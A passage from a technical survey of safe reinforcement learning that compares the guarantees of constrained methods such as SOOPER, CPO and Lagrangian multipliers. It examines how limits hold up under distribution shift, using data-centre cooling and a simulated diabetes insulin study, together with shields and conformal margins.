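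$$\sum_{i<t}\gamma^i c_i + \gamma^t\,\bar Q_C(s_t,a_t) < d.$$

If the inequality fails, the prior policy chooses the action instead.

Suppose the server room has a daily budget of 0.5 degree-steps, ignoring discounting, and has used 0.2 by noon. The agent proposes 10 °C water. If the pessimistic estimate of further cost is 0.25, the total is 0.45 and the agent may go ahead. If the estimate is 0.35, the total is 0.55, which exceeds the budget, so the old rules (the prior policy) take over. The agent also trains inside a learned model where each run ends as soon as the prior policy would take over, so it learns better behaviour that doesn't trigger the switch.

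Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode of training. The proof assumes that random disturbances are independent and normally distributed, and that the plant responds smoothly, with known limits on how sharply it responds. A compressor that cuts out at a certain temperature would break the smoothness assumption. The proof also assumes that the learned model's error estimates are reliable and that the prior policy is safe in every plant consistent with the initial data. The old rules may not qualify as a safe prior policy, since they sometimes broke the limits in BCOOLER's trials.

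The theorem also requires a very pessimistic cost estimate, which adds the model's uncertainty at each step, multiplied by a weight, to the cost. With $\gamma = 0.99$, four state variables and the other constants set to 1, the weight is 297. An uncertainty of only 0.01 at a single step then adds about 3 to the estimate, six times the server room's daily budget, so the old rules would choose nearly every action.

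The practical version of SOOPER uses an ensemble of neural networks and measures uncertainty by their disagreement. In five simulated tasks, it kept to the budget throughout training even though the prior policy came from a simulator with the wrong dynamics. Wendl and colleagues then trained a small race car to reach a goal behind three tyres. Across five repetitions, the car stayed within its budget and ended with about twice the prior policy's reward. Each run began with a reset, but a cooling plant can't be reset. Wendl and colleagues list learning without resets as an open problem.

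### The guarantees side by side

| Method | What the proof limits | When it applies | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked actions | The limit at every step | Training and use | A model that covers everything the plant can do |
| Multiplier, average of policies | Expected cost, within a small error | After many updates | A policy with room to spare and a near-best policy for each multiplier |
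| Multiplier that keeps running | Long-run average cost | In use | The same, plus unbiased cost records |
| Multiplier with a bonus for randomness | Expected cost of the final policy, within a small error | After many updates | A table of states or linear features |
| CPO | Expected cost of the next policy, plus an often enormous overshoot | Each update that has a solution | Exact forecasts and an exact solution |
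| SB-TRPO, idealised | Expected cost, which falls to the lowest possible | In the limit of endless training | Finitely many states and actions, and exact updates |
| RSGF-RL | Expected cost plus a margin, with high probability | Throughout training | Very many runs per update, small steps and limited bias |
| SOOPER | Expected cost, with high probability | Throughout training | A safe prior policy, smooth dynamics and reliable error estimates |

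In general, only checking each action limits the temperature at every step. A budget of zero breaches would also do this if it were met exactly, but most of the other proofs allow some error. Wagner and colleagues prove that SB-TRPO's idealised update eventually reaches zero cost if any policy can. For the version they ran, they prove only that a small enough step reduces the cost, which is consistent with the breaches that remained in their tests.

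Every proof also assumes that the plant keeps behaving as it did in training, or at least stays within the range the model covers.

### What a learned cost critic changes

Most of these proofs assume that the expected cost is known or can be estimated without bias. In practice, a cost critic often estimates it, and the consequences differ between methods.

With a multiplier method, a biased critic makes the agent solve a problem with the wrong cost, although the duality gap for that problem is still zero. If the critic estimates that policy Y breaches the limit 8% of the time instead of 10%, using Y on 62.5% of days appears to meet the 5% budget, but the true breach rate is 6.25%.

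CPO is more sensitive to errors in the critic because it divides the average cost advantage by $1-\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 0.01 in the critic's average becomes an error of 1 in the forecast total, which is twice a budget of 0.5. This error is in addition to the overshoot in CPO's bound.

RSGF-RL's margin explicitly includes the critic's bias. Collecting more runs reduces the sampling error but not the bias. A designer who knew the margin could tighten the budget by that amount, but Mestres and colleagues have no tight estimate of the bias in the critics they used.

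SOOPER's guarantee holds only if its critic never underestimates the cost of returning to the prior policy. As with BCOOLER's filter, a mistake that all the networks share goes unnoticed, and the prior policy then takes over too late. A method that checks every action can use a critic instead of the model, but the proof fails if the critic wrongly accepts even one action.

The multiplier that is still updated after training can partly correct for an inaccurate critic, because its updates depend on recorded temperatures, not the critic's predictions. It rises if the server room spends more than 5% of its time above 27 °C. This correction comes only after the room has overheated, and it works only if the policy has learned to choose colder water when the multiplier is high.

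## Whether trained policies stay within limits in new conditions

A cooling plant eventually leaves the conditions its agent trained on, because summers get hotter, operators add servers and dirt builds up in heat exchangers. Any difference between training and operating conditions is a distribution shift. It can affect the states the agent encounters, the actions it takes, how the plant responds, or the sensors and limits that define a breach.

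### Four kinds of change

Suppose the training data include no outdoor temperature above 33 °C, and a heat wave brings 40 °C. The chiller's physics are unchanged, but the outputs of the policy and the cost critic now depend on how their networks extrapolate from cooler days. The policy might choose 9 °C water when only 6 °C would keep the room within its limit, and the critic might predict no breach.

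A heat wave can also push a policy over its cost threshold without any error in the predictions. Suppose a policy averages 0.2 degree-steps of breaches on ordinary days and 3 on hot ones. If 10% of days are hot, the average is 0.48, which is within a threshold of 0.5. In a summer when 30% of days are hot, the average is 1.04. The policy makes the same choices in the same states as before, and exceeds the threshold only because there are more hot days.

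The agent tries unfamiliar actions because it looks for savings that the old controller missed. If that controller never used 10 °C water on a hot afternoon, its records can't show what would happen. The cost critic fails in such cases, and so does the feasible action set if a learned model computes it. The policy then chooses unsafe actions, because it favours any action that the critic wrongly rates as safe. A check based on a physical equation, like the one Wang and colleagues used for airflow, is more reliable because the equation still applies.

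Fouled heat exchangers change the plant's dynamics. On the hot afternoon used earlier, the networks predicted a peak of 26.4 °C for 9 °C water. If fouling adds 0.8 °C to every peak, the true value is 27.2 °C, and three of the five setpoints stay within the limit instead of four. The filter still passes 9 °C with $\alpha = 1$ because its predictions describe the clean plant. Every sensor reading and setpoint is within the range seen in training, so a test for unusual inputs would not detect the problem.

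Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, treat changes in a system's dynamics as changes in a hidden parameter of the transition function. They note that shields and methods that track the remaining budget often assume this parameter is fixed.

A faulty sensor is worse in one respect, because it can hide a violation. If the inlet sensor reads 1 °C low, a room at 27.8 °C appears as 26.8 °C and the recorded cost is zero. The policy, the critic and the filter all rely on that reading. Updating the multiplier during use can't correct the problem, because the updates use the same recorded costs.

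The limit can also change. If the operator lowers it from 27 to 26 °C, a filter needs only the new number, and on the hot afternoon it would allow 6, 7 and 8 °C water. A policy trained on a penalty or a budget still uses the old limit, because its cost counted only degrees above 27 °C, and the threshold of 0.5 degree-steps applies to that old cost.

| Change | Example | What fails | How an operator could notice |
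|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar states | A heat wave | The policy and the cost critic | Readings outside the range in the records |
| Unfamiliar actions | 10 °C water on a hot afternoon | The cost critic, and any feasible set that relies on it | No earlier record of the action in similar weather |
| Changed dynamics | A fouled heat exchanger | The feasible set and the cost critic | Predictions that are consistently too low |
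| Changed sensor | A reading 1 °C too low | The recorded cost and everything that uses it | A second sensor that disagrees |
| Changed limit | 26 °C instead of 27 °C | The cost function and threshold used in training | The operator already knows |

Some changes fit more than one row. In an example from *DCoPilot* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), increasing the number of servers per rack from 10 to 15 raises a data centre's heat load from 700 to 900 kW. An agent that observes the servers' power encounters an unfamiliar state. If the agent doesn't observe it, the dynamics appear to have changed, because the same readings now lead to warmer air than before.

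### How much changed dynamics can add to the cost

We can bound the extra cost of a fixed policy if we know how much the transition probabilities have changed. Let $P$ be the transition probabilities in training and $P'$ those of the changed plant. Suppose they differ by at most $\beta$ in total variation for every state and action. Then the probability of any event, such as "the next reading is above 27 °C", changes by at most $\beta$.

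Let $V(s)$ and $V'(s)$ be the expected discounted costs from state $s$ in the two plants. Each equals the immediate cost plus $\gamma$ times the expected cost from the next state. The immediate costs cancel when we subtract one from the other:

$$V'(s)-V(s)=\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_a\Big[\sum_{s'}P'(s'|s,a)\big(V'(s')-V(s')\big)\Big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_a\Big[\sum_{s'}\big(P'(s'|s,a)-P(s'|s,a)\big)V(s')\Big].$$

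The first term comes from the differences at later states. It is at most $\gamma\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the largest difference at any state.

The second term is the effect of one step with the changed probabilities. When each step costs between 0 and $C_{\max}$, $V$ lies between 0 and $C_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. The worst change moves a probability of $\beta$ from the cheapest state to the most expensive one, which adds at most $\gamma\beta C_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Together these give $\Delta\le\gamma\Delta+\gamma\beta C_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, and therefore

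$$\Delta\le\frac{\gamma\,\beta\,C_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\beta = 0.01$ and $C_{\max} = 1$, the bound is 99, and the highest possible cost is 100. The bound therefore doesn't rule out that a change of one percentage point in the probabilities could turn a policy that never breaches the limit into one that nearly always does.

Such results are called simulation lemmas because they also bound the error from training in an imperfect simulator. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proves one similarly, by summing discounted one-step errors.

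A different argument roughly halves the figure. Imagine the two plants running side by side from the same state. At each step, they can follow the same path with a probability of at least $1-\beta$. Their costs are equal until they first separate, and after that differ by at most $C_{\max}$ per step. This gives

$$\Delta\le C_{\max}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(1-(1-\beta)^t\big)=\frac{\gamma\beta C_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma+\gamma\beta)}\approx 50.$$

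*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) also improves on the standard lemma, with a bound that grows more slowly than $\beta$ and is tight even in its constants.

Only an unusual plant would reach the bound of 50. Suppose the chiller never failed in training, but now has a 1% chance of failing at each decision, and nobody repairs it. If every step after the failure breaches the limit and costs 1, the expected discounted cost rises from 0 to about 50. If a repair always takes two hours, the cost rises only to about 7. The bound is a worst case because it covers cases where a small change has permanent consequences, which operators normally prevent.

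Total variation also does not measure how far a temperature has moved. Suppose the next inlet reading is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2 °C. If fouling raises the mean by 0.005 °C, $\beta$ is already 0.01, and if it raises the mean by 0.1 °C, $\beta$ is about 0.2. The bound is therefore close to useless for gradual fouling, even though a shift of 0.1 °C would rarely matter in a room with some margin.

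The version of the lemma in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) uses the average change over the states the policy visits and the actions it takes, and its constant is twice as large as the one above. Suppose fouling matters only at full load, where the probabilities change by 0.5. If the plant runs at full load 0.1% of the time, the average change is 0.0005 and the bound is about 10. If a heat wave raises that share to 10%, the bound rises to about 990, far above the possible maximum.

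### What records from a fixed rule leave out

A small example shows why BCOOLER's early networks learned so little about setpoints from the old controller's records. Suppose the old controller set the water temperature $s$ from the outdoor temperature $o$ by the rule $s = 13 - o/5$, which gives 10 °C water when it is 15 °C outside and 6 °C water when it is 35 °C. If the inlet air was 23 °C in the first case and 26 °C in the second, the records would pair warmer water with cooler inlet air, because the rule uses warmer water only in cooler weather.

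If the other readings lie on the same straight line, every model of the following form fits the records perfectly, whatever the value of $k$:

$$x = 20.75 + 0.15\,o + k\,(s - 13 + o/5).$$

The expression in brackets is zero in every record because the rule was always in force. The setpoint has no effect if $k = 0$, but if $k = 0.8$, each degree of warmer water warms the inlet air by 0.8 °C.

If the agent now considers 10 °C water when it is 35 °C outside, the first model predicts 26 °C and the second 29.2 °C. Ten more years of records from the same rule wouldn't show which model is right. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the similar but more general point that methods for handling new tasks without further training are designed for more varied data than real datasets contain.

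Small deliberate changes to the setpoint would help, as BCOOLER's random exploration did. If the controller sometimes used 7 °C instead of 6 °C on hot days, comparing the results would give an estimate of $k$ near the rule's usual choice. That estimate would be much less informative about 10 °C water, because the room may respond differently that far from the usual setting.

### Why an ensemble can agree on a wrong answer

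To see why disagreement among the networks doesn't reveal a mistake they all share, write the prediction of network $i$ for action $a$ as

$$f_i(a) = y(a) + b(a) + e_i(a),$$

where $y$ is the true peak, $b$ is the error that all the networks share and $e_i$ is the rest of that network's error. When we compare the predictions with their own average, both $y$ and $b$ cancel. The standard deviation $\sigma$ therefore measures only the differences among the $e_i$, and a large shared error can go with a very small $\sigma$.

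Training keeps the networks' shared error small near the training data. Further away, there are no measurements to correct it, and networks with the same design and training data tend to extrapolate in the same way. Different starting weights make the networks differ somewhat, but they don't make up for the missing measurements.

Suppose the records for mild afternoons cover only 6, 7 and 8 °C water, with peaks of 23.0, 23.8 and 24.6 °C. All ten networks extend this nearly straight line and predict about 26.2 °C for 10 °C water, with $\sigma = 0.15$. But the cooling coil reaches its capacity above 9 °C, so the true peak is 27.4 °C. The filter would pass 10 °C water at any $\alpha$ up to 5.3, and BCOOLER used 1. Raising $\alpha$ enough to reject 10 °C water would also block many safe setpoints in conditions that the records cover well.

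### Eight algorithms on unseen patients

*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides the most direct measurement of whether constrained policies stay within limits outside training. Kwon, Lamp and Feng trained eight constrained algorithms on simulated patients with diabetes and tested them on patients not used in training.

Every five minutes, the agent recommends a dose of insulin and a meal. It observes 14 quantities, including a noisy glucose reading, the insulin still active in the body and the time until the next planned meal. It can't observe how sensitive the patient is to insulin or how fast the body absorbs it, and these differ from patient to patient. The simulator blocks some dangerous recommendations, such as insulin when glucose is already low, so even policies without a shield have some protection.

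Kwon, Lamp and Feng simulated three kinds of patient (type 1 diabetes, type 2 with an insulin pump and type 2 without one) in three age groups. For each of the nine combinations, they trained an algorithm on one patient for five million steps, about 48 years of simulated time, then fixed the policy and tested it on nine other patients. Training runs lasted one day and test runs seven, and the results are averages over three random seeds.

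Time in range is the percentage of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The risk index is a clinical score that rises as glucose becomes dangerously low or high.

| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, new patients | Change in points | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | −10.6 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
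| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | −11.7 | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | −12.7 | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | −10.4 | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.3% | 75.2% | −10.1 | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | −8.9 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.8% | 74.4% | −8.4 | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | +2.0 | 20.3 | 20.0 |

Seven algorithms lost between 8 and 13 percentage points of time in range on new patients, or two to three hours a day. The study's targets were a time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5. On average, all seven met both targets on the training patient and missed both on the new ones. PCPO kept even its training patient in range only 37% of the time, so its result reflects failed training and doesn't show how well it transfers to new patients.

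The seven algorithms include multiplier methods, CPO and methods that correct each update in other ways. On new patients, their averages differ by less than four points, which is much smaller than the drop in each one's average. Choosing a different constrained algorithm would therefore have done little to prevent the drop.

### How far the result carries over to a cooling plant

The test changes both the patient and the length of the run, so part of the drop could come from errors that build up over a week. According to an appendix, however, the results for the training patients also cover seven days. If this applies to the main comparison, the drop comes from the change of patient rather than the longer run. A one-day test on the new patients would have settled the question.

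The clinical measures also differ from the cost used in training, which had a limit of 100 per one-day run. That cost gives extra weight to severe highs and lows and to rapid changes in glucose. Kwon, Lamp and Feng report that it rises and falls with the risk index, but they don't compare the new patients' costs with the limit. Such a comparison would have to account for the length of the run, because costs add up and a limit of 100 for one day corresponds to 700 for a week. The drop therefore shows that control got worse by clinical standards, but not how often a policy exceeded its cost limit.

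Training on one patient is also an extreme case, chosen by the study to represent a shortage of data. An agent trained on many patients might have lost less. A plant operator with records from several summers has data from more varied weather, but perhaps from only one chiller in one condition.

Blood glucose resembles an inlet temperature in some ways. Insulin acts with a delay, as cold water does, and a meal raises glucose much as a burst of computing heats the room. Hidden differences between patients resemble fouling or the heat stored in a building's walls.

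Glucose is dangerous when it is too low or too high, and nobody can remove insulin from the body once the patient has taken it. Among new patients with type 1 diabetes, Kwon, Lamp and Feng found that CPO's policy produced low-glucose events at a rate of 12.4% and high-glucose events at 0.3%. The server room, by contrast, has only an upper limit. It also has a setpoint, 6 °C, that is nearly always the safest choice, and the agent can return to it after 15 minutes. An office comfort band is more like the glucose case, because people can be too hot or too cold.

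Testing a policy on a new patient is also more like moving it to a new building than like running it in the same building after a season of fouling. The study supports the warning that a policy can meet its limits in training and miss them elsewhere, but its loss of 8 to 13 points isn't an estimate for any cooling plant.

Performance also fell in *SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026), where a safety filter stayed on throughout. A simulated four-legged robot reached a 90% success rate during training but only 61.4% in a strongly changed environment. Success here means completing the route, so some of the failures may not have broken any safety limit.

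### The evidence from buildings and data centres

Few equivalent measurements exist for cooling. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues find too little evidence that building controllers work across climates, and very few studies testing them under the heat waves projected for coming decades. They also warn that reported energy savings of 25 to 50% may be too optimistic if equipment degrades or people use the building differently over time.

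Most tests also take place in simulators, where fouling and faulty sensors occur only if someone programs them in. Of the 28 studies of control methods counted in the review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, 18 relied on simulation or recorded workloads alone, and five had evidence from real equipment. These numbers are approximate because one person classified the studies from their abstracts. The review also cites a field study in which performance fell as conditions changed, and another which found that simplified assumptions about occupants make simulated results look better.

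The closest equivalent to the diabetes test is Li and colleagues' test in a simulated data centre. They trained a reinforcement learning agent for one temperature limit and one number of servers, then let it run for 40 days. They changed the limit on day 14 and the number of servers on day 28. After these changes, the agent breached the temperature limit by a daily average of up to 4 °C, and each retraining took about ten days.

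The agent's inputs didn't include the new limit, so it kept aiming for the old one, as any policy with a fixed limit would. The change in servers is the better test of whether a policy can handle a new heat load. In both cases, the agent learned its limit through a penalty in the reward, so the experiment doesn't show how a policy trained to a CMDP threshold would perform. The simulator's models were also learned from operating records and may be inaccurate for loads outside those records.

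In a separate comparison across many limits and server numbers, the agent trained for a single case had average temperature breaches of 1.0 to 8.8 °C, depending on the task, compared with 0.05 to 0.36 °C for a simple PID program written by a language model. The PID program used more energy on some tasks, but it applies a new target immediately. A more advanced policy can therefore be worse at keeping a limit than a conventional controller.

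There is also evidence that policies can transfer to new conditions. Li and colleagues' own system takes the temperature limit and the server load as inputs and generates a policy for them. It kept breaches below 0.1 °C through changes to both, without retraining. However, the new cases lay within the ranges covered in training, which were limits of 22 to 27 °C and loads of 100 to 150 servers. The test therefore shows that a policy can interpolate between cases it has trained on, which is easier than handling a load or a limit outside those ranges.

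Boitel and Zhang (2026), in *Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on rooms whose thermal behaviour varied at random, and conclude that this is a practical way to build controllers that work across different buildings. *ADAPT* (2026) tested transfer between summer and winter and between Stockholm and Arizona, and reports much greater robustness than earlier methods. These results are good evidence that learned controllers can sometimes transfer to new conditions. They don't establish that a controller stays within a limit, because a policy can breach a temperature limit half as often as another policy and still overheat the room.

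*Building2Building* (2026) states that policies trained the usual way, in one building, rarely transfer to others. Its remedy is to train on a large collection of buildings that includes the target building. This agrees with the positive results above, where the new conditions were also part of the training distribution.

Another option is to avoid transfer by training the agent in the building itself. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* reports that agents found building-control policies that performed well with no earlier data. It also says that most real settings are probably too complex for an agent to be deployed safely without prior training, and an untrained agent may breach the limit while it learns.

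Zhan and colleagues' policy ran for 2,000 hours without a breach, which shows that a policy trained on existing records can stay within its limits on real equipment. But 2,000 hours is less than three months, too short to include every season or much fouling.

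## Ways to keep the limits when conditions change

The most direct way to prepare a policy for a changed plant is to list the possible changes in advance and require the policy to meet its cost threshold under all of them. This works only for the changes listed. Other methods check actions while the plant runs, keep the agent close to what its records cover, or limit how much control it gets.

### Planning for a whole set of plants

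A robust constrained Markov decision process replaces the single transition function with a set $\mathcal{U}$ of possible ones:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{U}} J_R(\pi,P)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{P\in\mathcal{U}} J_C(\pi,P)\le d.$$

The policy must keep breaches within the allowed total even in the plant where it causes the most, and the designer judges its reward in the plant where that reward is lowest. These may be different plants.

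In the earlier example, a 5% budget let the agent use the lower-power policy Y on half of all days and the breach-free policy X on the rest, at an average of 105 kW. Suppose the set also contains a fouled plant where Y breaches the limit 20% of the time instead of 10%. The agent can use Y on only a quarter of days, and average power rises to 107.5 kW. If the plant stays clean, the breach rate is 2.5% and half the budget goes unused.

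The cost grows with the size of the set. On the hot afternoon described earlier, the average forecasts put the peak inlet temperature at 26.4 °C with 9 °C water. If fouling can add some number of degrees to every peak, an agent that must respect 27 °C in the worst case has these choices:

| Largest rise in the set | Warmest setpoint that stays within 27 °C | Power | Extra power |
|---|---|---|---|
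| 0 °C | 9 °C | 99 kW | none |
| 0.8 °C | 8 °C | 105 kW | 6% |
| 1.5 °C | 7 °C | 112 kW | 13% |
| 2.5 °C | 6 °C | 120 kW | 21% |
| 3.5 °C | none | – | – |

The plant pays the extra power every day, including the days when its heat exchangers are clean.

To make the calculation tractable, robust methods usually let the worst case differ for every state and action. The cost critic then satisfies

$$Q_C(s,a)=c(s,a)+\gamma\max_{P\in\mathcal{U}(s,a)}\sum_{s'}P(s')\,V_C(s').$$

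This allows for a plant that is fouled whenever the agent picks 9 °C and clean whenever it picks 8 °C. No real heat exchanger behaves like that, so the policy is more cautious than it needs to be. Training is also harder, because a robust problem can have a duality gap.

Training on randomly varied buildings takes less computation but gives a weaker guarantee, because it usually limits only the average breach rate across plants. A policy with an average rate of 5% could breach the limit 2% of the time in clean plants and 8% in fouled ones.

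### A shield that forecasts each action

A run-time shield can respond to the plant's current behavior without making the policy cautious for every plant it might have to control. Kwon and colleagues added one to the policies in their diabetes study after training. It takes the insulin doses that the policy rates highest, pairs each with every available meal size, and forecasts the patient's glucose for each pair.

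The clinical lower limit is 70 mg/dL, but the shield penalises any action whose forecast dips below 80. It has a similarly tightened upper threshold. The penalty $M(s,a)$ changes the policy's probabilities:

$$\pi_{\text{shield}}(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \pi(a\mid s)\,e^{M(s,a)}.$$

$M$ is zero if an action passes and −5, −10 or −15 if it fails. The value for failing actions is chosen for each algorithm on validation data.

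The forecasting model adapts to each patient without retraining. It produces several candidate glucose curves and combines them using weights fitted by least squares to the patient's recent history. In a cooling plant, a model built the same way would use this week's readings to tell a clean coil from a fouled one.

The table gives the change in time in range, in percentage points, when the shield was added.

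| Algorithm | Type 1 | Type 2 with pump | Type 2 without pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | +4.7 | +13.5 | +5.2 |
| CUP | −0.2 | +4.2 | +3.7 |
| FOCOPS | +3.1 | +3.5 | +5.4 |
| CRPO | +7.8 | +8.0 | +11.8 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | +8.1 | +14.2 | +4.5 |
| RCPO | +6.9 | +12.7 | +0.9 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | +5.8 | +4.1 | +0.7 |
| PCPO | −0.1 | +2.0 | +2.9 |

The average gain across these 24 results is 5.6 points, which is a real improvement but smaller than the 13 to 14 points highlighted in the abstract. With the shield, 14 of the 24 combinations met both of the study's targets for time in range and risk, compared with only two without it. PCPO gained little because the shield can only reweight the actions a policy proposes, and PCPO's were poor.

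The forecasts may not account for all of the improvement. The shield also has fixed rules, including one that discourages large insulin doses whenever glucose is in the normal range, and the comparison tests the shield as a whole.

A simpler shield with fixed rules and no forecasts did worse overall, because it withheld insulin, and glucose then climbed too high. But in type 1 diabetes, it led to fewer low-glucose events than the forecasting shield for all eight algorithms. With CPO, the rate was 1.8% with the simpler shield and 5.5% with the forecasting one. The server room has only an upper limit, so a crude rule that sometimes overcools it would waste energy without causing a breach. The case for forecasting is therefore weaker there than in diabetes.

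### Does the theorem cover what the shield does?

The shield comes with a theorem. Let $G_\tau(a)$ be the true glucose at time $\tau$ after action $a$, and $\hat G_\tau(a)$ the forecast. Suppose that for any action, the forecast is too high by at most $\varepsilon$ throughout the horizon with probability at least $1-\alpha$:

$$P\Big(\max_\tau\big(\hat G_\tau(a)-G_\tau(a)\big)\le\varepsilon\Big)\ge 1-\alpha.$$

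If the shield's threshold is $\varepsilon$ above the clinical limit, any action it permits keeps glucose at or above that limit with probability at least $1-\alpha$. For example, if the limit is 70 and $\varepsilon$ is 10, a permitted action has a forecast of at least 80, so the true value is at least 70 as long as the forecast is at most 10 too high.

A penalised action can still happen. Suppose the server room's policy gives 10 °C water a probability of 40% and the shield rejects it. A penalty of −5 multiplies the action's weight by 0.0067, which lowers its probability to about 0.45%. If the policy had given it a probability of 99%, the same penalty would lower that only to 40%, while a penalty of −15 would lower it to 0.003%.

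If all five setpoints fail, they get the same penalty, which cancels out, so the policy acts as if it had no shield. The diabetes shield forecasts only the doses the policy rates highly, so when all of those fail, its formula shifts probability towards doses it hasn't checked.

The forecast check is also switched off when glucose is between 60 and 80 mg/dL, because Kwon and colleagues found that small errors near the boundary made the shield overreact, for instance by repeatedly recommending sugar. The policy therefore acts without the check just above and just below the limit, although the simulator still blocks insulin below 70. Below 60, a fixed rule takes over and strongly favours a rescue meal.

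A subtler problem is that the theorem treats the action as fixed, whereas the shield picks actions by their forecasts. Suppose 9 °C water would overheat the room on some afternoons, and the forecast misses this 5% of the time. The shield then permits 9 °C on 5% of those afternoons, which fits the assumption, but the room overheats every time it does so. The assumption limits the chance that a given action is both unsafe and permitted, but the chance that a permitted action is unsafe can be much higher.

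The more unsafe candidates there are, the higher the chance of mistakenly passing at least one, as in BCOOLER's search for low energy use. With four unsafe candidates and an independent 5% chance of error on each, the forecast would pass at least one on 18.5% of afternoons. To keep that total to 5% however the errors are correlated, its error probability would need to be at most 1.25% for each candidate.

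The size of the errors matters most. Kwon and colleagues chose the margin of 10 mg/dL as about twice the model's typical error of 4.4. In a separate test on unseen patients, the average absolute error was much larger for some groups:

| Age group | Type 1 | Type 2 with pump | Type 2 without pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 30.0 | 20.0 | 19.1 |
| Adolescents | 16.3 | 8.8 | 8.6 |
| Adults | 12.8 | 8.1 | 8.4 |

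In five of the nine groups, the average error exceeds the margin. If the errors for children with type 1 diabetes were normally distributed around zero, a single forecast would be more than 10 mg/dL too high about 40% of the time. The theorem still holds, but only with an $\alpha$ too large to be useful. Adapting the model to each patient reduced these errors by just 1 to 10%.

The shield made the CPO evaluation about 33 times slower, but speed is less of a concern when there are five or fifteen minutes between decisions.

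### Margins that learn from past errors

Conformal prediction sets the margin from recorded forecast errors, without assuming that they follow a normal distribution. Suppose the server room has 99 past errors, each the true peak minus the forecast. The margin is the 95th smallest. If the past errors and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 100 is equally likely, the next error is equally likely to have any rank, so it has at least a 95% chance of falling at or below the margin.

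In general, for $t$ past errors and a permitted miss rate $\delta$, the margin is the error with rank

$$q=\lceil(t+1)(1-\delta)\rceil.$$

If the 95th error is 0.6 °C, the average forecast of 26.4 °C for 9 °C water becomes an upper value of 27.0 °C, and the setpoint just passes.

Fouling breaks the assumption that new errors are exchangeable with old ones. If it adds 0.8 °C to every true peak, the 0.6 °C margin is large enough only when the error without fouling would have been −0.2 °C or lower. If those errors are normally distributed around zero, coverage falls from 95% to about 29%, and the drop can't be detected until the new errors are measured.

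If the weather is the only thing that has changed, the designer can correct the margin by giving past errors from hot days more weight. This requires knowing how much more common hot days have become and having records from some of them. Reweighting doesn't help with fouling, where the same weather and setpoint now lead to a different temperature.

Adaptive conformal prediction adjusts the margin as errors arrive. A simple version is

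$$\Gamma_{t+1}=\Gamma_t+\eta\,(m_t-\delta),$$

where $m_t$ is 1 if the last error exceeded the margin $\Gamma_t$ and 0 otherwise. Adding up the changes over $T$ steps gives

$$\frac1T\sum_t m_t-\delta=\frac{\Gamma_{T+1}-\Gamma_1}{\eta T}.$$

As long as the margin stays within a fixed range, the right side shrinks towards zero and the long-run miss rate approaches $\delta$, no matter how the plant changes.

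But the margin grows only after a miss. With $\eta=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, each miss raises the margin by 0.095 °C and each success lowers it by 0.005 °C. To make up for 0.8 °C of fouling, the controller needs at least nine misses, and some of them may be breaches. The average miss rate also doesn't show when misses happen, so they could all fall in a heat wave. If the inlet sensor reads low, the recorded errors are wrong and the margin adapts to the wrong value.

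### Inferring a hidden change

In their 2025 paper on hidden parameters, Kwon and colleagues combined adaptive conformal margins with a model that estimates the plant's current behaviour. The model, called a function encoder, predicts the next state as a weighted sum of functions learned in advance:

$$\hat s_{t+1}=\sum_i b_i\,g_i(s_t,a_t).$$

Only the weights $b_i$ change during use, and a least-squares fit to recent transitions supplies them. Suppose one function describes a clean coil and another a badly fouled one. For 9 °C water they predict peaks of 26.4 and 28.0 °C, and for 8 °C water 25.6 and 27.2 °C. If recent peaks have fallen halfway between the two functions, each gets a weight of 0.5. The forecasts become 27.2 and 26.4 °C, so the shield rejects 9 °C. (Real learned functions rarely correspond to conditions that one could name.)

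This shield lets the policy act without a check when the system is far enough from any hazard. Otherwise, it samples several actions from the policy, predicts the next state for each, and subtracts a conformal margin from the predicted distance to the hazard. It then picks at random among the best-scoring actions that pass this check. If none pass, it uses the least bad one, which may still be unsafe, so that the system always has an action to take.

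The accompanying theorem limits the long-run share of steps in breach to

$$\delta+\bar\epsilon\,(1-\delta).$$

Here $\delta$ is the permitted miss rate, which was 2% in the experiments, and $\bar\epsilon$ is a number between 0 and 1 that accounts for, among other things, moments when no safe action is available. If $\bar\epsilon$ is zero, the bound is also 2%, or about two of the server room's 96 daily decisions. At $\bar\epsilon=0.1$ the bound is 11.8%, and at 1 it rules nothing out. The theorem doesn't give the value of $\bar\epsilon$, so it is more useful for identifying where breaches could come from than for limiting them.

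The experiments used two simulated robots on four tasks. In training, gravity, friction, mass and two other properties varied between 0.3 and 1.7 times a standard value. The tests used multiples from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5, and added obstacles. The full method, which also trains the policy to avoid costly regions, combined low breach rates with high reward on all four tasks. CPO also had few breaches but earned less reward. The earlier algorithms had one advantage, since they received the true hidden values while the new method had to infer them.

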